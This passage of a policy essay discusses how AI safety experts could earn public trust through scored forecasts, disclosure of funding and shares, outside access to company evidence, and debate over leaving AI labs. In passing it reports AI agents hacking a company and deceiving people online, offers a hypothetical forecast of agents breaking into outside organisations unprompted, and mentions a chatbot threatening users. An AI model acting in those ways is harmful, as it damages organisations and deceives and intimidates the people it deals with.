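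Kapoor and Narayanan tried something simpler in November 2025. They and the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI overtaking people within a few years, published a list of points they agreed on. Both sides thought that alignment was unsolved, that companies should be more transparent, and that a secret, sudden acceleration of AI research would be bad. The list is only a statement of opinion, but it shows that people can support outside checks on companies without accepting the most alarming forecasts.

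Unlike Berkeley Earth, neither project re-examined disputed data. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models would be a good candidate for re-examination. Anthropic could give the unredacted figures to a sceptical economist under a confidentiality agreement. The economist and METR would agree on the method beforehand and publish the result whatever it was.

The climate case suggests keeping expectations for joint studies low. Berkeley Earth's result persuaded Richard Muller, who ran the project, but not the blogger Anthony Watts. A joint study can persuade people who are undecided or who trust the critic, but a critic whose reputation depends on being one may never concede.

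### A warning that events can check

In September Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described recent cases of AI agents hacking a company and deceiving people online. If progress continued at its current pace and companies did not take safety more seriously, he wrote, "I expect much worse to come". Many readers would agree with him, but nobody could later establish whether he had been right. A version that events could check might read:

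> There is a 40% chance that during 2027, AI agents from a leading company will break into computers at three or more outside organisations without anyone having told them to, and that the company, a government agency or METR will confirm it. This forecast applies only if no new law slows AI development first.

The probability and event are invented for illustration. The new version has a deadline, a threshold and a judge. It also states a condition, so that nobody can count the forecast as a false alarm if governments heed the warning and slow AI down.

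One such forecast proves little, because an event with a 40% chance often doesn't happen, but a record of many forecasts can be scored. The Brier score for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 40% forecast scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if the event happens and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it doesn't. Suppose a worried expert gives a 40% chance to each of 20 events and a sceptic gives 5% to each.

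| Average Brier score | 8 of the 20 events happen | 1 of the 20 happens |
|---|---|---|
| Worried expert (40%) | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Sceptic (5%) | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The worried expert wins clearly in the first case and the sceptic in the second. Each could write half of the questions, to stop either from choosing easy ones.

Few people in AI do this consistently. Benaich (2026) makes predictions every year in *The State of AI Report*, an investor's annual survey of the field, and later grades them. Most concern business and technical progress. Bengio and colleagues added forecasts to the latest edition of their report and could easily grade them in a later one.

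Scored forecasts can't test the warning about extinction, and the participants in the 2024 study expected near-term events to change their minds very little. But a record of accurate forecasts would give the public a reason to listen to the experts' explanation of how AI systems behave. Climate scientists earned some of their standing through temperature projections that proved accurate.

### Access to company evidence

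METR's study of Anthropic is the best existing example of outside access, and its redactions show the limits of that access. Benton, who left Anthropic for METR, wants companies to disclose how fast their systems are improving, report accidents and near misses, and submit to independent assessment. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that an open letter in October also asked for AI security breaches to be made public. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

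A company that redacts evidence could label each deletion as either a commercial secret or information that would help rivals speed up, and let the outside assessor confirm the label. Readers would then know how much of the evidence the company had removed to protect its business.

Voluntary access has a serious weakness because the company can withdraw it. An assessor who publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. Casper and colleagues therefore want laws that produce evidence before anyone decides on stricter rules, and they list 15 goals for such laws. They point out that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its chatbot threatened users in 2023.

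Governments do not always share what they learn. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House has announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI but is not releasing it publicly. Giving officials legal access would do little for public trust if the results stayed secret.

### Who pays and who owns shares

Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 people who wrote a well-known article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers might reasonably have wanted to know about these ties, since the article argued for a high standard of evidence before governments imposed far-reaching rules.

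People who warn about AI face the same question. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of posts after Jacob Coxon's resignation that called such warnings a paid influence campaign. Johnston says industry insiders with their own motives promoted many of the posts, but accepts that well-funded groups are working to spread concern about AI.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) answers the charge with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the worry, but it doesn't show whether a particular expert has a million dollars in shares.

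In a short statement, an expert could name her employer and main funders, say whether she owns shares in an AI company and roughly how much of her wealth they represent, and mention whether her employer reviewed what she wrote. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, he said in one sentence that he had shown the post to its communications staff and was speaking only for himself.

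Opponents will quote these statements, and research on doctors suggests that disclosure sometimes lowers trust. But if a reporter finds the shares first, the audience learns both that the expert owned them and that the expert hadn't disclosed them.

### Findings and policy advice

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasted experts who argue for one policy with "honest brokers", who set out a range of policies and what each would do. He accepted open advocacy but objected to experts who promote a policy while pretending only to report the science, which is close to policy overreach as defined here.

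Eisenhower's science advisers acted as honest brokers in 1958 when they listed several thresholds for a test ban, with the risk and benefit of each. An AI panel could do the same for possible limits on training runs. It would estimate how many companies each limit would cover, how much it would delay useful products and how easily someone could evade it, and leave the choice to legislators.

Bengio plays both roles. His team's report recommends no policy, but in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* in September, he told governments that "we must act now". Two weeks later he wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". That is a strict value judgement, since societies accept some risk of catastrophe from nuclear power and from research on viruses. He did not present it as a finding, but a reader who rejects it may wonder whether it influenced what went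 into the report. A different chair, or a rule that the chair stays out of policy campaigns, would remove that doubt.

Such a rule would also silence one of the people best able to explain the danger. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. An expert who keeps quiet about policy until the evidence is conclusive helps those who benefit from delay.

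Based on the experiments described earlier, individual experts can probably recommend policies without losing much credibility if they say where the science stops. Official assessments would risk more credibility by doing so, as the IPCC's reviewers warned.

### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

On 8 October, Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the leading companies. He admits there are "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

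Bengio openly states that he has an interest here. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and writes that it needs "people like you". Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

By contrast, Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he left a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. According to a summary of his argument, he thinks this may be the most useful thing he can do, although he also supports restraining AI's capabilities. Others who favour staying at AI companies argue that a safety-minded company can develop cheap precautions for rivals to copy, and that less careful people would replace anyone who left.

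Alexander opposes what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), in which worried employees resign and tell the world why. As Buterin describes it, Alexander wants to keep open the option of safety-minded companies building very powerful AI first, using their lead to make it safer, and releasing it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin replies that this amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate the world with AI, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys speed up.

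The dispute is mainly about whether resigning or staying makes AI safer, and nobody has good evidence on that. The effect on credibility is a separate question. Someone who resigns gives up future pay, which makes her warning look more sincere, but she may keep shares that outsiders don't know about. Her knowledge also goes out of date quickly when companies release new models every few months.

Employees who stay can speak out too. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view, which had not happened after earlier resignations. Speaking out has not been easy at every company. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. It dropped the terms after press reports and said it had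 never taken anyone's shares.

Outsiders can sometimes work with insiders without joining their companies. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who wrote a paper with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, said that companies had often not deployed safeguards internally. Chan and Manning could criticise the companies without risking their jobs.

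The atomic scientists' experience doesn't settle whether experts should leave or stay involved. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project and Hans Bethe went on advising the government, yet both had influence and were free to speak in public when it mattered.

### Ranking the responses

The table lists the responses with the best combination of evidence and cost first. This order is a judgement. "Evidence" means evidence that a response would make experts more credible.

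| Response | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give ranges and label policy views as opinions | Fairly strong: experiments with thousands of people found little loss of trust | Almost none |
| 2. Publish dated forecasts and score them | Moderate: accurate projections helped climate science, but nobody has tested the effect on trust | Low, apart from the embarrassment of being wrong |
| 3. Disclose pay, shares and funders | Mixed: disclosure can lower trust, but discovery is likely to lower it more | Low |
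| 4. Give outsiders access to company evidence | Moderate: independent checks upheld the temperature record | High for companies, with some risk of helping rivals |
| 5. Run joint studies with critics | Limited: Muller changed his mind and Watts did not | Moderate |
| 6. Write joint assessments with governments | Limited: the IPCC informs governments, but its reforms had no clear effect on public trust | High: more than 100 experts for each edition |
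| 7. Test monitoring methods before a treaty | One good precedent, which took two decades | Very high |
| 8. Leave the companies | Almost none either way | High for the person, and it may cost the public an informed witness |

Individual experts could adopt the first three responses on their own this week. Outside access comes fourth only because it takes more resources. It addresses withheld evidence, one of the causes of credibility crises that AI safety shares most clearly, and personal candour cannot replace outside access.

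Testing before treaty negotiations begin ranks low as a way to gain trust, but it is the only response that can come too late. If Washington and Beijing began serious talks next year, their experts would have to start with very little shared data, as the seismologists did in 1958.
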